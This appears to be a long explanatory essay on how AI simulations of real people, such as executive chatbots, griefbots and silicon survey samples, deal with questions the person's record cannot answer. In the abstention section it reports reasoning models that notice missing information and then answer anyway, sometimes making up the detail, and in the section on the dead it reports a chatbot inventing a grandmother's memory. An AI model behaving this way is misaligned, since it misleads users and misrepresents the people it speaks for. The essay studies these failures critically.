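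The audit was more informative within a single model. Given one response from the half with the most over-inference and one from the other half, the model's own audit identified the worse response 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A builder could use the audit to choose which replies a person should review first. The test compared whole responses, so it doesn't show that a model can tell whether an individual claim is supported.

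Asking the model for inferences before it starts writing looks more promising. When models just listed what they could infer from the three facts, with reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. The comparison is loose, since a model can end a list when it has no more evidence but has to finish a dating profile. Even so, it would be worth having a simulation list what the record supports before it writes a reply, though Sun and colleagues didn't test whether that makes the reply more faithful.

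Checking that a model's quotations are real only partly shows whether the record supports its answer. In a repeat of the dilemma study with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 97% of the passages the model quoted to support its predictions were in the transcript, but its accuracy was only 0.357, lower than if it had always predicted the most common answer. Software can confirm that a quotation exists, but someone still has to judge whether it is enough to answer the question.

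Questioning the simulation in character is even less reliable. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) told simulated people that they had never heard of a real item, then asked whether they knew it. Across 96 of these questions to each of two models, no simulated person claimed to know the item. But their ratings showed that the model's knowledge of the items was still affecting their answers.

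### Answering only when confident

A builder can also let the simulation answer only when its confidence reaches some threshold, *t*. Researchers call this selective answering, and two numbers describe how well it works:

share answered = questions with confidence of at least *t* ÷ all questions

error on those answered = total error on the answered questions ÷ number of answered questions

With a higher confidence threshold, the model answers fewer questions. Its error on those it does answer falls only if it tends to be more accurate when it is more confident.

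Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tried this with 88 people who take online surveys for pay. Each gave demographic details and completed three surveys on subjects such as crime, healthcare and terrorism. GPT-4o then predicted the person's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the number it produced. If this was above 75%, the model answered for the participant; otherwise, the question went to the participant. In the experiment, though, participants answered every question themselves, without first seeing the prediction.

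The twins answered 51.1% of the questions. Their mean error on these was 0.97 points, compared with 1.22 points for all the predictions, including those that the system had held back. These figures are enough to calculate the mean error on the deferred questions, *e*, because the overall error is a weighted average:

0.511 × 0.97 + 0.489 × *e* = 1.22

*e* = (1.22 − 0.496) ÷ 0.489 ≈ 1.48

The paper's appendix reports 1.47, and rounding explains the difference. On average, the predictions the system held back were half a point worse than those it used, so the model's confidence carried some information about its accuracy. If we count participants' own answers as correct, a survey completed partly by the twin and partly by the person would have an average error of about 0.50 points per question.

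The confidence figures were much too high, however. GPT-4o's average confidence on the questions the twins answered was 88.8%. If that were the real chance of matching the participant's exact answer, only 11.2% of these answers would have been wrong. But the average error was 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, where the biggest possible miss is 6 points, so at least 16% of the answers were wrong (0.97 ÷ 6). If the misses averaged a more realistic two points, nearly half were wrong.

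The 75% threshold therefore didn't mean a 75% chance of being right. The researchers chose it by experiment to balance accuracy against the number of questions answered, and a different model or survey would need its own threshold.

### High confidence in the average person

The results from Chan and colleagues also don't show why the model was confident. A token's probability can be high because the record contains strong evidence, or because nearly everyone would give the same answer.

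Suppose a model has to predict whether the man in the opinion survey agrees with two statements, and it assigns these probabilities to "agree":

| Statement | Without his record | With his record |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters at work | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Full-time staff should work four days for five days' pay | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both predictions pass a 75% threshold, but only the one about the four-day week depends much on his record. The one about honesty is based on what people in general would say. If he is one of the few who disagree, the model will misrepresent him with 96% confidence despite the threshold.

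Chan and colleagues didn't compare their twins with each question's average answer, so some of the improvement from 1.22 to 0.97 may have come from selecting questions on which most people agree, rather than questions on which the model had learned something about the participant. Di Cursi and colleagues had a similar problem with Facebook posts.

A builder can check whether an answer draws on the person's record by asking the model the same question with and without the record. If the probabilities hardly change, the model is answering as the average person would. Running it again with a stranger's record would show whether a change is specific to this person. A large change shows that the simulation is using the record, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right, since related evidence often pointed to the wrong answer in the dilemma study.

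A model's confidence can also rise because of what it has just written. In the survey experiment, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the participant before answering, so the probability it gave each number depended partly on that summary. If the summary called someone a firm conservative on little evidence, the model might then be almost certain of answers that the record left doubtful.

### Calibrating confidence

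A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the individual. A program that predicted the most common answer for everyone, and used the share of people who give that answer as its confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to digital twins that build a personality profile from a user's conversations. The system leaves most fields empty when it has too little evidence. It can also use conformal prediction to give a set of possible values instead of a single one.

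The method starts with people whose true values are known. For each of them, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true value, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then finds the score that about 90% of cases don't exceed. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new person includes every value with a probability of at least 0.15. For the executive and the four-day week, with probabilities of 0.55 for a trial, 0.30 for no and 0.15 for yes, the set would contain all three answers, which fairly reflects how little evidence her record provides.

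In tests on social media posts and personal essays, these sets contained the true value 92.1% to 97.6% of the time and averaged 2.3 to 2.9 values each. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also narrowed. For GPT-5.4 on the essays, it fell from 0.326 to 0.214, where 0 is perfect. But the predictions hardly improved. GPT-5.4's average error on the social media posts fell only from 0.268 to 0.265, on a scale from 0 to 1.

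Those tests covered personality traits, and opinions may be harder. The 90% target also depends on new cases resembling the ones that set the threshold. Calibrating a simulation on questions close to the record doesn't ensure that it will meet the target on unfamiliar subjects. It would be sensible to set a separate threshold for each grade of support, using held-out questions of that grade. Otherwise, good results on questions the record nearly answers could hide frequent errors on the rest.

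### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

These checks help only if the simulation acts on them, and models often detect that something is missing but answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that models should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or leave unclear what the user wants. Others are closer to the problems a simulation faces because they lack a necessary detail, concern events after the model's training or depend on personal viewpoint. In one example, a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without mentioning the dog's weight.

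Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did worse than ordinary ones. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were developed from. They often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing detail. Letting them reason at greater length improved accuracy on questions that had answers, but generally didn't increase abstention and sometimes reduced it. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Instructions describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

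The models in that study were old by late 2026, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer ones. It tested reasoning models from six families, and they were worse than people at recognising when they couldn't answer, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. Most comparable versions without reasoning training did better. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working, but kept reasoning anyway.

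The researchers then trained several small models, rewarding them for stopping once they had established whether they had the necessary information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and their reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer ordinary questions. The habit therefore comes at least partly from training. Neither study covered the largest commercial models of late 2026 or tested a model speaking as a particular person.

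Training can also make a refusal easier for software to recognise. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, which a program can detect by looking for the exact words.

A builder can also take the decision away from the model that writes the reply. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a question-answering system that determines the reason for a refusal before the language model starts writing. It distinguishes a subject that is missing from its source material from one that is present but lacks the necessary information. The executive's chatbot could work the same way, with a separate step that grades each question. That step would grade a question about gifts to charity *nothing relevant* and one about the four-day week *related disposition only*. The model speaking in her voice would then have to keep to the response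 the builder had chosen for that grade, however confident it was.

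## Choosing to extrapolate, flag the gap, ask the person or refuse

The simulation's choice should depend not only on how well the record supports an answer, but also on what a right answer is worth, how much harm a wrong one would do, and whether anyone can reach the person. For example, a guess with a 70% chance of being right may be fine if an employee asks which film the executive would pick for the staff party, but reckless if the employee asks about pay.

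### A rule for choosing

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, b the benefit if it is right, and c the cost if it is wrong. Silence counts as zero. A plain answer, with no warning that it is a guess, is then worth on average

pb − (1 − p)c

which is better than silence when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

Suppose an employee asks the executive's chatbot whether the executive supports a four-day week. Say that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, because the employee might turn down another job or cancel a nursery place relying on it. The threshold is 4 ÷ 5, so the chatbot should answer plainly only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

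Flagging the answer as a guess lowers both the benefit and the cost. The employee can do less with a guess, but is also less likely to cancel the nursery place because of one. If a flagged guess keeps 0.6 of the benefit and 0.2 of the cost, the two options are worth

plain answer = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

flagged guess = 0.6p − 0.8(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.8

A flagged guess scores higher than silence when p is above about 0.57, and a plain answer scores higher than a flagged guess when p is above about 0.89. At p = 0.7, a plain answer scores −0.5 and a flagged guess scores 0.18.

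The thresholds move a long way with the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Refuse below | Flag between | Answer plainly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (which film to show) | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 (the four-day week) | 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20 (a promise to a client) | 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.98 | 0.98 |

Flagging is worthwhile only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. When the employee tells the team what "the boss thinks" and drops the warning, flagging removes less of the harm. If flagging left half the harm instead of a fifth, the range in which it is best would shrink from 0.57–0.89 to 0.77–0.83. If it left 0.6 of both the harm and the benefit, it would never be the best choice.

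All these values are invented, though researchers have measured p, at least for questions like the ones they held out. With the fullest record, Park and colleagues' simulations matched 72.8% of survey answers, so the model would flag its answer to an average question if a mistake counted as a loss of 4. After an hour's interview, GPT-5 was right on 40% of the dilemmas, which would be too low to answer. Nobody has measured the other quantities for simulations of real people: how much a right answer helps the user, how much a wrong one harms the person or anyone else, and how much a flag reduces each.

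A builder can roughly estimate how bad a wrong answer is by asking the executive how many right answers would make up for it. If she says nine, a plain answer needs a 90% chance of being right. Her reply will be a judgement, but a builder who never asks still sets a threshold. It is usually zero, because a model answers everything unless told otherwise.

The formula leaves out the harm that a right answer can do. The chatbot that correctly predicts Monday's announcement on Thursday has still spoken before the executive told her board. That harm, u, comes off the value of the answer whether it is right or wrong:

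pb − (1 − p)c − u

If u is as large as b, no degree of accuracy justifies answering. This is how the rule accounts for the fact that a good prediction doesn't give the model authority to speak for the person.

### What existing designs do with an unanswerable question

Some systems avoid the problem by using only recorded answers. The USC Shoah Foundation, which collects testimony from survivors of the Holocaust and other genocides, films survivors answering questions and plays their answers back verbatim when museum visitors talk to the recordings. According to the foundation's *What is Dimensions in Testimony?*, an interviewer asks about 1,000 questions, and each answer becomes a separate clip. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, describes the recordings as "non-generative" and counts more than a dozen museums that use them.

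*New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) explains how an early version of the system chose a clip. Speech recognition turned the visitor's question into text. A statistical model, trained on pairs of questions and answers, predicted which words a suitable answer would contain, and the system ranked the survivor's recorded answers by how closely they matched the prediction. If the best answer scored below a threshold, the system instead played a clip in which the survivor asked the visitor to repeat the question or changed the subject.

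The team set the threshold with a version of the rule above. Too low a threshold lets unsuitable clips through and too high a one holds back good clips, so the software searched for the value that best balanced these errors on its training questions. Traum and colleagues note that designers usually prefer a system that fails to answer to one that answers wrongly, which means taking c to be larger than b.

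The survivor also recorded the non-answers, so the refusals are in his own words. The editors kept his long pauses. They joined clips with a visible dissolve so that viewers could see where each answer ended, although in theory they could have smoothed the joins with animation.

The project also worked hard to leave fewer gaps. Its staff gathered questions from students, historians and people who had heard the survivor speak, and recorded his answers. They then let people question the recordings and used the new questions to plan another round of interviews. They ended up with more than 1,700 clips, which could answer 95% of museum visitors' questions. The system returned a suitable clip a little over two-thirds of the time. So for up to 28% of questions, the survivor had recorded an answer but the software failed to find it. In most of these cases, the system gave a non-answer.

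The incorrect clips were real testimony played in reply to the wrong question. Traum and colleagues found that most of them were still related to the visitor's subject, which makes the mistake less jarring but sometimes harder to notice. If a visitor asks about a war that began last year and gets the survivor's remarks on war in general, the words are his, but he never applied them to that war.

Other companies let a model write new sentences but restrict the material its owner can give it. Delphi, an American start-up, builds a chatbot from its customer's own content and instructions. One customer is Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about managing products. When the writer for The Straits Times asked his chatbot about launching an imaginary peanut brittle company, it asked who the customers were, was told they were children, and said the real customers were the parents. Rachitsky had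 probably never discussed peanut brittle. The advice is sensible, but almost any marketing consultant would give it, so it may come more from the model's general training than from his podcasts. Restricting the uploads limits the record but doesn't stop the model from going beyond it.

Ask Me Anything, a small service on which customers had built 66 AIs, promises in *A personal AI built from your own words* to mark every answer *Known* if it comes from what the owner provided, *Inferred* if it is a guess from the owner's views, and *Unknown* if the AI can't tell. The owner can amend any reply. The service also interviews owners about gaps in their documents, so it asks them some questions before a visitor does.

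Ask Me Anything's *Meet Helen* demonstrates the labels with Helen Jones, an invented retired head teacher whose record lists 47 memories, stories and opinions. According to one entry, she has never given inheritance tax much thought. If a visitor asks for her view, the model should therefore answer "I've never thought about it" and label this *Known* rather than *Unknown*, because the record shows that she has no opinion. Few records contain entries like this, but an interviewer could easily collect more.

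*Inferred* is a much broader label. Helen fought for two years to keep her library open on Saturdays and still sits on its board. She would almost certainly oppose closing it on Saturdays, but might or might not support a higher local tax to pay for the Saturday hours. Both answers would be labeled *inferred*, although they have different grades of support. The company gives no figures on how often the labels are correct, and the tests of models auditing their own claims are a reason to want those figures.

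Free role-play has no procedure for gaps. In Manning and colleagues' study of chatbots of the dead, a team member read each GPT-4 reply before sending it, but changed little and asked for a new one only when a reply didn't fit the conversation. One participant's chatbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The participant was moved and wondered where the line had come from.

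| Design | When the record has no answer | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers only | Plays a recorded non-answer | A genuine clip may answer a different question |
| Clone limited to uploads | Usually composes an answer | General training fills the gap in the person's style |
| Labelled replies | Marks the reply *Unknown*, or guesses and marks it *Inferred* | Labels may be wrong, and *Inferred* covers strong and weak guesses |
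| Free role-play | Composes an answer | Nothing separates invention from the record |

### When a guess becomes a commitment

A personal agent that speaks for a living person at work can misreport their opinions, and it can also affect other people's plans. If it tells a client "we can deliver by March", people start planning around that date.

Jeremy Allaire's chatbot began as a tool that helped him draft his own writing. It could guess freely then, because he read every guess before anyone else did and deleted the bad ones. He then opened it to his staff, and told The Straits Times that people could use it before they brought something to him. The model and the record may be identical in the two uses, but in the second no one checks a guess before an employee acts on it. An error can now do more harm, so by the rule above the threshold for guessing should be higher.

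Some stand-ins carry little of this risk. The chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, addressed a board meeting through a video of his AI avatar. If he approved the script, the avatar didn't commit him to anything he hadn't chosen. The risk would be greater if board members could ask the avatar questions, because it might give answers he hadn't approved.

*Dittos* (Leong, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested stand-ins that took part in meetings in place of an absent colleague. After focus groups with 24 employees of a large technology company, ten teams (39 people in all) met with a stand-in. One version looked and sounded like the colleague and the other did not. The lookalike showed promise in creating a sense of presence and trust and in informing the team's decisions, but participants worried about reputation and accountability. A hidden human operator ran the stand-ins,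 so the study didn't measure how often a language model would guess wrongly. Its results suggest that colleagues may rely more on a guess delivered with the absent person's face and voice.

*Meeting Delegate* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as stand-ins for meeting participants, using transcripts of real meetings. About 60% of the models' contributions covered at least one of the real participant's main points. Some models spoke up readily and others held back. These models are now old and newer ones would probably cover more, but mentioning one of the right points is a low standard for a stand-in that has to agree to a budget.

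What personal agents have, and most other simulations lack, is a person they can ask. Let a be the cost of asking, which includes the delay and the interruption. If the person's reply is reliable, asking is worth b − a, and a plain guess beats it only when

p > 1 − a ÷ (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 4 and a = 0.5, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% likely to be right. If c is 20, as with the promise to a client, the threshold rises to about 98%. A flagged guess is not the best choice in either case, because the agent loses less by asking for the real answer than by guessing. If the executive is on a long flight and a rises to 0.8, flagging the answer about the four-day week is best when the agent is between about 71% and 89% likely to be right, and asking is still best below that range. Once a is greater than the value of the answer, the original rule applies again.

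Asking the person is also less of a burden when many people have the same question. If forty employees ask about the four-day week, the agent needs to interrupt the executive only once. Her answer then becomes part of the record, and the agent can give it, with its date, to the other thirty-nine.

An agent should check with the person before it promises money, time or other people's work, before it accepts or turns down an offer, and before it takes a position on anything the person hasn't announced. In each case, someone may act before the person can correct a mistake. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assistants in general should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

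The person can also settle many of these cases in advance. An executive might let her agent accept any internal meeting under half an hour and decline sales calls. The agent then follows her instructions, which is safer than predicting her mood.

In meetings, unlike in email, colleagues can read silence as consent. If the chair asks for objections and the stand-in says nothing, the minutes may record that everyone agreed. The stand-in therefore has to abstain aloud, with something like "I can't agree to that for her, but I'll have her answer by Thursday." Because this promises an answer, the stand-in needs a reliable way to reach her by then.

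### When the person is dead

The daughter has no one to forward her question to, so nobody can check a guess about her father's opinions.

Manning and colleagues' study suggests that many bereaved people care less about this than a designer might expect. Its 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, each spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot that spoke as the dead person and 20 minutes with one that spoke about them. They judged the chatbots mainly by whether a reply felt right. One man's chatbot had his stepfather's background correct, but it opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "That's not him anymore", the man said, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother used, but other Spanish phrases put her off. Another woman found the chatbot that spoke about her grandmother more like her grandmother, because both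 talked at her without a real exchange.

Some participants benefited greatly. One said the first-person chatbot gave her closure she had badly needed. She got that benefit whether or not the replies were accurate, so under the decision rule, low accuracy is no reason to withhold them. This supports letting these chatbots speak freely.

The study supports that argument only to a limited extent. Participants had a single session, the researchers present had explained that the system was a simulation, and a team member screened the replies. Participants reported how the conversation felt, but they weren't using it to make a decision or learn about the past, and the researchers didn't check later what they remembered.

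A longer study gives some reason to worry about memory. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes how researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. One woman showed her grandmother's chatbot a photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and the woman had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this. Had she forgotten it, she wondered, or "did the agent invent it?" According to SmarterArticles, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward has since named this sort of harm "mnemonic distortion".

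The scarf story is more dangerous because it fits its subject emotionally. A clumsy invention, like the stepfather's greeting, reminds the user that they are talking to a simulation, but they may come to remember a convincing one as something that happened. So a builder can't use the user's satisfaction as a check on accuracy.

The two findings are compatible if the builder sets different rules for different kinds of reply. The chatbot can freely use the tone, humour and endearments the daughter has told it about, and it can ask how her week went. It shouldn't produce a memory that isn't in the record, because she can't check it and it may displace something true. If she asks whether to take the four-day job, it can tell her that her father always put family before money and ask what she thinks he would have made of the hours. She then does the extrapolating, drawing on years of knowing him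 that the model lacks.

Flagging a gap has a drawback here that it doesn't have in an office. One participant in Manning and colleagues' study was uncomfortable when a chatbot introduced itself as a representative of his grandfather, "someone I barely even know". Another preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". Several participants liked the idea of switching between the two, so a builder could let users choose the first person for company and the third person for questions about what the person thought.

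### Performance or assertion

People who defend free role-play often compare the model to an actor. An actor who says, as Churchill, that Britain will never surrender isn't lying, and nobody expects a disclaimer. If a simulation's guesses are also a performance, the rules of honesty don't apply to them.

Developers partly accept the comparison in their published rules. In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent of the Model Spec, the honesty rules cover sincere assertions. Role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Claude, Anthropic's model, may take on a persona that a company gives it but must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

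The daughter set up her own role-play, so this exception covers her case. It doesn't cover the employee's, because the company wrote the instructions and the employee came to find out what the executive thinks.

Under the chain of command in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, instructions from a developer (here, the company that builds the executive's chatbot) outrank those from a user (here, the employee), and OpenAI's own higher rules outrank both. If the company tells the model to answer everything in the executive's voice and the employee asks it to stick to what she has said, the model should normally follow the company unless a higher rule forbids it. The Model Spec also lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the mistakes models should avoid, and it recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm.

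OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Questions put to a simulation often contain such premises. For example, an employee who has heard a rumour may ask the chatbot why the executive supports a four-day week, and a model that is only trying to stay in character will supply reasons.

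In October, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. Playing a role can conflict with this. If the executive never hedges, a convincing performance of her will sound certain about the four-day week, even though the model has almost no basis for the answer. General rules about honesty don't settle whether the model should sound as certain as she would or express its own uncertainty.

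More detailed examples might help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. He finds the new version of the spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

A better test than who set up the role is whether the listener could reasonably complain on learning that the person thinks otherwise. Suppose a student has a model stage an argument between Churchill and Napoleon about smartphones. If a historian then proves that Churchill would have loved smartphones, the student has lost nothing, because the argument was a performance. The employee who cancelled a nursery place has a serious complaint, because the answer was an assertion about a real woman's views, whatever voice it came in. Similarly, an advertiser is responsible for what an advert claims about a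 medicine, even if an actor in a white coat says it.

If the company has told its staff to consult the chatbot before they approach her, it has invited them to rely on the answers. It is then a weak defence to say that everybody knows chatbots invent things and the employee should have known better.

The test can give different results within one conversation. The grandmother's scolding tone about the scarf was performance, and her granddaughter enjoyed it as such. The claim about the scarf became an assertion when the granddaughter began to wonder whether it had happened. At that point a simulation should leave the role, even if she set it up, and tell her that nothing in the record mentions a scarf. In a survey simulation, by contrast, all the output is assertion, because the researcher reads it only as a prediction of what the man in the opinion survey would have ticked, even though the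 prompt tells the model to play him.

### The case for guessing freely

The decision rule gives silence a value of zero, but an advocate of free extrapolation can fairly object that silence can do harm. An employee who gets no answer about the four-day week still has to decide about the nursery place, and will guess what the executive thinks from office gossip. If that guess has a chance q of being right, with the same benefit b when right and harm c when wrong, then the value of refusing is qb − (1 − q)c. The simulation's answer is better whenever p is greater than q, even if p is well below 0.8, and a model that has read every memo she wrote should be right more often than a guess based on gossip.

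This is right about the baseline, and builders should take it seriously when they are tempted to refuse everything. But the risks are different. The employee knows that a private guess is only a guess, and may keep looking for a better answer before cancelling anything. Given an unflagged answer in the executive's voice, the employee stops looking and can quote it to others. The argument therefore supports a flagged guess, which gives the employee the benefit of the memos while making clear that the answer is uncertain.

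The model also has to be more accurate than the employee, and it may not be. On the dilemmas, a model that had read an hour-long interview did no better than always guessing the most common answer. People who have worked with the executive for years may well predict her better than that, but nobody has tested this with executives' chatbots.

### The case for never guessing

The best argument for strict refusal is that the employee gets most of the benefit of a right answer, while much of the harm from a wrong one falls on the executive, who has to deny something she never said. Adding b and c together implies that the company may damage her reputation as long as enough employees find the chatbot useful. A ban on guessing avoids this. It is also much easier to check than a threshold, because a tester only has to look for a source behind each answer and doesn't have to trust a model's estimate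 of its own accuracy.

The answer to the first point is to let the person whom a wrong guess would harm set the threshold for guessing. The executive may choose to forbid guessing altogether. Others choose differently, and Rachitsky even tells people who want his advice to ask his chatbot. A blanket ban would overrule him to protect a reputation he is willing to risk. The argument still applies fully to people who never had the choice, including most of the dead.

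Recorded testimony shows that a system can work without composing new answers, but this takes many recordings and predictable questions. The Shoah Foundation's partners devised prompts for more than 2,000 contributions from one survivor, and museum visitors tend to ask similar questions about a life whose main events are decades old. The executive's staff will ask about things that happened that morning, which existing recordings would not cover.

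A chatbot that isn't allowed to guess can still be useful by quoting the person it simulates. It might reply, "She hasn't said anything about a four-day week. In March 2025 she told staff, 'I judge people by results, not hours.'" The employee may read too much into that, as the auditor did with the dilemma transcripts. But the executive did say it, and the employee can see that she wasn't talking about a four-day week.

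## Filling in answers for survey respondents

An employee asks the executive's chatbot one question and reads one reply, but a researcher who simulates the man in the opinion survey may collect answers from thousands of simulated respondents and will probably never read his. If nobody in the sample has answered the question, every simulated answer is an extrapolation. The researcher then publishes the answers as a total, a comparison between groups or a correlation between two questions, and the same error can be harmless in one of these and serious in another.

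Suppose a simulation is wrong about whether 30 people in every 100 support a four-day week. If it counts 15 supporters as opponents and 15 opponents as supporters, its total for support is exactly right, but if it counts 30 opponents as supporters, the total is 30 points too high. Errors that cancel in the total can still distort comparisons between groups. If the 15 missed supporters are all young and the 15 extra ones are all old, the simulation will misstate the difference between the generations.

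A model overstates the correlation between answers when it infers them from the same trait. If it infers people's views on both taxes and the four-day week from their party, those views will look more closely linked than they are. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* reports this kind of distortion in simulations of three misinformation surveys, where models exaggerated the link between believing a false story and sharing it.

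### The first silicon samples and their critics

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023, using GPT-3 and 12 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The model predicted each respondent's answer to one question from their answers to the others. According to *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), the simulated answers had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the real ones.

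Critics soon tested more than the averages. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), had models fill in a census questionnaire and found that a simple classifier could tell the models' answers from real census data with very high accuracy. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), had ChatGPT play real election-survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but according to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the estimates of how these feelings varied with characteristics such as age or party were wrong, and some pointed in the opposite direction.

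### Four models against a lookup table

Those studies used models that are now several generations old. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four newer models with a much cheaper method, a table of how people with the same demographic details usually answer. They used ten questions from the American GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question. They built the table from half of the real respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

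| Basis for the prediction | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The figures are the shares of individual answers that each method matched exactly. When the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, the best model did as well as the table on the American questions but was still 11 points behind on the international ones. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion.

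Item means and lookup tables work only if people have already answered the question. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found that models matched 52% of answers to unseen questions, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a statistical model trained on people from the same population.

The errors in Chen and colleagues' groups were larger and more misleading. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. With Sonnet, the typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one, and the model misidentified the most extreme group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A union using such a simulation to find out who most wants a four-day week could easily campaign to the wrong people.

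Some answers also depended on the order of the options, which shouldn't matter. Reversing it changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American questions, while running the same prompt again changed only 1% to 3%.

### Audits of whole questionnaires

A sample can have the right averages and still be useless for studying how attitudes relate to each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid* with a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on how closely they resembled the human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between questions.

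The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with the same spread and correlations as a real dataset, scored 0.82 after learning only from other employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

The simulated data would also have supported false findings. Seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another, were absent from the human data, but four of them were statistically significant in the simulated data.

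By October the same researchers had tested 47 models for *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The best model still only matched the copula. In five of ten product lines, the newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no newest release did clearly better.

This follow-up weakens one of the original comparisons. A second group of 100 real employees scored lower than the best models, so with samples this small the score can't show that the models are worse than a new group of people. The follow-up also suggests that the profiles partly explain the models' poor results. A regression using all the profile information predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees, so the profiles contained little that any model could use. Both audits use one survey from one small country,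 but *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports a similar result on two other surveys, where every model was worse than a copula at producing the combinations of answers that real people give.

### Totals that come close

The case for silicon samples is stronger when the researcher needs only a total. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, 16 models were as accurate as random samples of 6 to 23 people, depending on the model. On 250 poll questions newer than any of the models, the range was 7 to 49, higher partly because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better.

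On a question that splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about 7. That is respectable accuracy for a few pence, but the errors are uneven. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Asking another model doesn't identify these questions, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

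Models can predict survey answers well without having memorised them. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 survey about instant noodles in South Korea. The best model predicted each brand's share under 12 promotions with an average error of 5.5 points, compared with 18 points for assuming that promotions made no difference. But that assumption predicted the spread in how many packets people would buy better than any model did.

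Familiarity with the subject made a large difference in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report from the polling firm Verasight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it published its prompt and its error on every question. The firm simulated 1,000 American adults from census records, estimated their politics from about 15,000 earlier interviews, and had GPT-5.4 assign probabilities to their possible answers to 16 questions.

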